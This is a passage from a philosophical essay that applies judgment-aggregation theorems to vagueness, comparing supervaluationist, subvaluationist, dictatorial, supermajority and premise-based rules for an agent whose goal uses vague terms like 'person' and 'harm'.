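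Majority voting goes wrong because it can accept two claims separately but reject their conjunction. Stage 3 is a person on six precisifications and a grade 3 injury is harm on six, so each claim has a majority. Both claims are true on only four precisifications, which is not a majority.

The first condition may seem irrelevant to an agent with only one set of precisifications, because it concerns what the rule would do with others. List and colleagues reply that the truth of a sentence can vary with the facts, so the rule should work for different verdicts. They also prove a version for a single fixed set of verdicts, which replaces independence with the requirement that any two sentences true on the same precisifications have the same overall status, adjusts sensitivity to match, and requires the overall verdicts to be consistent. Supervaluationism is again the only possibility. This version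 seems to fit better when a goal's wording is already fixed.

### Truth on at least one precisification

Replacing the second condition with one about untrue sentences leads to the opposite theory. Under the new condition, if the denials of all the untrue sentences together imply the denial of another sentence, that sentence is also untrue. The only rule that meets this and the other four conditions is *subvaluationism*, on which a claim is true if it is true on at least one admissible precisification, and false if it is false on at least one. Borderline claims are then both true and false.

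*Vagueness: Subvaluationism* (Cobreros 2013) explains that the theory accepts no outright contradictions. "Stage 3 is a person" and "stage 3 is not a person" are both true, but their conjunction is false on every precisification and therefore not true. So a subvaluationist can't always infer "A and B" from A and B separately. *Modus ponens*, the step from A and "if A, then B" to B, can also fail.

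This gives subvaluationists two different answers to the sorites argument. If the argument uses the general premise that a non-person never turns into a person at the next step, they reject the premise, as supervaluationists do. But the argument can also use separate steps:

- If stage 1 is not a person, neither is stage 2. This is true with the threshold at 3 or 4.
- If stage 2 is not a person, neither is stage 3. This is true with the threshold at 2 or 4.
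- If stage 3 is not a person, neither is stage 4. This is true with the threshold at 2 or 3.

All three steps count as true, but "stage 4 is not a person" is false on every precisification. Modus ponens fails at the last step because "stage 3 is not a person" is true only when the threshold is at 4, and the conditional is false there.

Rosanna Keefe objects that two forms of the same puzzle should have the same answer. Cobreros replies that supervaluationists have a matching asymmetry, since they accept that some stage is the last non-person but don't accept this of any particular stage. He adds that subvaluationism can explain why each step of the argument looks true, because on that view each step is true. This is an advantage, but giving up modus ponens is a serious drawback for an agent that has to reason from its goal to its actions. Odrowąż-Sypniewska, in *Heaps and Gluts*, finds the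 solution unsatisfactory and argues that subvaluationism has all the main shortcomings of its rival.

Ordinary speech doesn't clearly favour either supervaluationism or subvaluationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people said "both" of borderline cases as readily as "neither". Chase notes in *Voting and vagueness* that some philosophers have argued for subvaluationism from its formal symmetry with supervaluationism, but treats the philosophical motivation for each theory as a separate question.

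The difference affects what an agent reports. Suppose an agent must report success if it is true that the goal is met, and failure if it is true that the goal is not met. Under subvaluationism, the agent would report success in fifteen of the sixteen single-injury outcomes and failure in nine, so it would report both in eight of them.

### One precisification decides

Many people want truth to be classical, with every sentence either true or false and never both. List and colleagues show that no rule can provide this and also meet the other conditions. Classical truth satisfies both versions of the second condition, so the rule would have to be both supervaluationism and subvaluationism.

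If we give up sensitivity, the only rules left are those on which a single precisification decides every sentence. Social choice theorists call such a rule a *dictatorship*. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting follows from the same mathematical result. It says that only a dictatorship can combine individual rankings of three or more options under certain modest conditions.

The theorem implies that some precisification is decisive but does not identify it. This matches the epistemic account of vagueness, on which one threshold for "person" is correct although nobody can know which. The theorem also fits views that keep classical truth and say it is indeterminate which precisification is correct, such as the one Roberts recommends. Someone who finds a hidden boundary incredible can instead treat the theorem as a reason to give up the principle that every sentence is true or false, so the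 theorem is not an argument for such a boundary.

The match also depends on there being finitely many precisifications. If development is continuous, "person" might have infinitely many possible thresholds. The results about supervaluationism and subvaluationism would still hold, but the result about dictatorship wouldn't. Some rules would then make every sentence true or false without letting any single precisification decide. Mathematicians can prove that these rules exist but can't construct one, so an agent couldn't follow one.

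### Raising the threshold

A designer who finds unanimity too strict could instead require a supermajority, whose size depends on how the claims are logically connected. A set of claims is *minimally inconsistent* if it is inconsistent but removing any one claim makes it consistent. Let k be the size of the largest such set among the claims under consideration and their negations. If the agent accepts only claims that are true on more than (k − 1)/k of the precisifications, its verdicts will be consistent.

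In the case of the stage 3 being, the largest minimally inconsistent sets have three members, such as "stage 3 is a person", "a grade 3 injury is harm" and the denial that both are true. So k is 3, and the threshold has to be above two thirds, or at least seven of the nine precisifications.

List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, explains why any three claims that are each true on more than two thirds of the precisifications must be consistent. Any two of them are true together on more than one third of the precisifications. The third is true on more than two thirds, so it must overlap with that group. All three are therefore true on at least one precisification, which would be impossible if they were inconsistent.

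With a threshold of seven, the agent leaves open all three claims about the being at stage 3. But suppose its plan would cause two injuries, one of grade 3 to a being at stage 2 and one of grade 2 to a being at stage 3. "The first injury harms no person" and "the second injury harms no person" are each true on seven precisifications, but both are true together on only six. The agent would accept that each injury is compatible with its goal, but not that the plan is.

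Such an agent doesn't contradict itself, but it fails to accept what follows from its own verdicts. Dietrich and List prove that once k is greater than 2, only unanimity is guaranteed to prevent this. List compares the problem to the lottery paradox, in which someone believes of each of a million tickets that it won't win, and also believes that one of them will.

The required majority also rises as the agent considers more claims. There are nine ways to combine a threshold for "person" with one for "harm". Each is correct on exactly one precisification, so its denial is true on the other eight. Given the penumbral connections, the nine denials can't all be true, although any eight can. So k is now 9, and the agent has to require truth on more than eight ninths of the precisifications, which means unanimity.

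List suggests that people might settle for avoiding blatant inconsistencies, where an inconsistency is more blatant the fewer claims it involves. A threshold of seven out of nine rules out inconsistencies among four or fewer claims, and a threshold of eight rules them out among eight or fewer. That may be good enough for a person who considers a few claims at a time, but it is less reassuring for an agent that draws conclusions from everything it accepts.

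### Which precisifications get a vote

List and colleagues regard dropping sensitivity as one of the least interesting ways out of their theorem, because unanimity is still required within a smaller group of precisifications. But it matters a great deal to a designer which precisifications are in that group. For example, if the group includes only those that put the threshold for "person" at stage 2 or 3, "stage 3 is a person" becomes true.

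The designer can reach the same verdict without dropping any condition, by calling the threshold at stage 4 inadmissible from the start. The theorem applies to any set of precisifications, so it doesn't determine which ones belong in the set.

*Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (Dietrich and List 2006) proves a closely related result using a different condition, *anonymity*, which requires the rule to treat all voters alike. Anonymity also leaves unanimity as the only option. It is a better reason for unanimity when all the precisifications are equally admissible, because there is then no basis for ignoring any of them or making one a dictator.

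The best argument against unanimity is that a single wrongly admitted precisification can stop an agent from counting a three-year-old as a person. Under a supermajority rule, the agent would still count the child as a person despite that mistake. A designer has reason to worry about such mistakes because it is vague which precisifications are admissible.

But the verdict of a rule that counts precisifications can depend on how finely we divide them. Suppose an embryologist distinguishes five points between stages 3 and 4 at which personhood might begin, where we had recognised only one. "Stage 3 is a person" is now true on two thresholds out of seven instead of two out of three, so the majority verdict changes from true to false even though nothing about stage 3 has changed. The claim is indeterminate under the unanimity rule both before and after, because a finer division of the same range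 adds no new verdict about stage 3. This seems a stronger reason for unanimity than the theorem, at least where nobody can justify a way of counting.

### Judging several sentences together

The fourth condition is the most disputable. It is one reason why supervaluationism can make "A or not A" true when neither half is, which is objectionable to anyone who thinks the truth of a compound sentence should depend on the truth of its parts. Strong Kleene logic drops the condition. It assigns truth values to simple sentences by unanimity and to compound sentences by its truth tables.

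Other rules give up the condition but keep classical verdicts, apart from ties and gaps. List and colleagues describe three from judgment aggregation, without taking a stand on whether any is a plausible account of truth:

- A *premise-based* rule takes a majority vote on certain basic claims and deduces the rest.
- A *priority* rule goes through the claims in a fixed order. It takes a majority vote on each one unless earlier verdicts already settle it.
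- A *distance-based* rule chooses the consistent set of verdicts that has the fewest disagreements with the precisifications in total.

For the injury at stage 3, calling both simple claims and their conjunction true produces 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 disagreements. The other consistent options produce 13, 13 and 16, so the distance-based rule counts all three claims as true. The table compares the rules. Its priority rule starts with the conjunction and then moves to the claim that stage 3 is a person.

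| Rule | Stage 3 is a person | A grade 3 injury is harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | neither | neither | neither |
| Truth on one precisification | both true and false | both true and false | both true and false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Premise-based | true | true | true |
| Priority | true | false | false |
| Distance-based | true | true | true |

The priority rule implies that a grade 3 injury is not harm, although it is harm on six of the nine precisifications. The rule would imply that a person was harmed if the two simple claims came first. Dietrich and List find the same dependence on order in the government's decision. If the government votes first on whether the country has the weapons, and then on the principle, it deduces that it shouldn't act. If it votes first on the action and then on the principle, it deduces that the country has the weapons. When k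 is greater than 2, unanimity is the only rule with the same threshold for every claim that avoids this dependence.

The premise-based rule avoids arbitrary orders if the designer chooses sensible premises. But if the premises are all the simple claims about stages and grades, the rule in effect puts both thresholds at 3, the middle of each range. This turns the vague goal into a precise one that the designer never stated. An agent that can't wait for an answer could reasonably act on the precise goal, but the rule's result is a poor reason for it to believe that a grade 3 injury at stage 3 definitely harms a person.

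Weighting the precisifications doesn't by itself avoid the theorem. A designer could give some precisifications more weight than others and have the agent accept any claim supported by more than half the total weight. That rule still judges each sentence separately, so the theorem applies to it. It will sometimes accept two claims and reject their conjunction, unless one precisification has more than half the weight and is therefore a dictator. Weights can help only as part of a rule that considers several sentences together, such as a weighted version of the distance-based rule.

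### Majorities and "better than"

Counting causes similar trouble when an agent ranks options. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles 2007) compares two treatments of "better than", using the example of a university department choosing between a better researcher and a better teacher. On the supervaluationist treatment, one candidate is better only if every admissible way of weighing research against teaching ranks that candidate higher.

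The economist Amartya Sen had already proposed a similar idea in 1973. He counted one distribution of income as more unequal than another if it is more unequal on every relevant measure. When the measures rank two distributions differently, Sen's theory makes it false that the first is more unequal and false that the second is, while a supervaluationist says that both claims are neither true nor false. Piggins and Salles think that Sen's theory would need only a small change to become supervaluationist.

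The second treatment uses fuzzy logic, in which "the researcher is better" is true to some degree between 0 and 1. Piggins and Salles point out that this conflicts with a general version of Broome's collapsing principle, which says that if "A is better than B" is truer than "B is better than A", then A is better than B. Any two numerical degrees are either equal or unequal, so the principle would leave no room for a range of indeterminate comparisons. Piggins and Salles suggest that someone who accepts the principle could use degrees that can't always be ranked against each other. A fuzzy theorist could reply more simply by using Elson's example of the three countries to reject the principle.

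Piggins and Salles also report the objection, often illustrated by a man drifting off to sleep, that fuzzy logic ignores penumbral connections and so can make a contradiction partly true. They add that someone who no longer accepts that every sentence is true or false may not see why such contradictions must be completely false. That reply is less convincing for "A is better than B and B is better than A", which the meaning of "better" seems to exclude.

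If we measure degrees by counting precisifications, as Katz does, the general collapsing principle amounts to ranking options by majority vote. Suppose the department has three candidates, X, Y and Z, and there are three admissible precisifications of "better", each giving nearly all the weight to one criterion.

| Main criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | X | Y | Z |
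| Teaching | Y | Z | X |
| Administration | Z | X | Y |

X is better than Y on two of the three precisifications, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. A department that kept switching to a candidate who is better than its current choice on most precisifications would never stop switching. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and Dietrich and List show that a threshold above (k − 1)/k prevents it when there are k options. Here that again means unanimity. Under unanimity, none of the three comparisons is settled, but it is super-true that one of the candidates is best.
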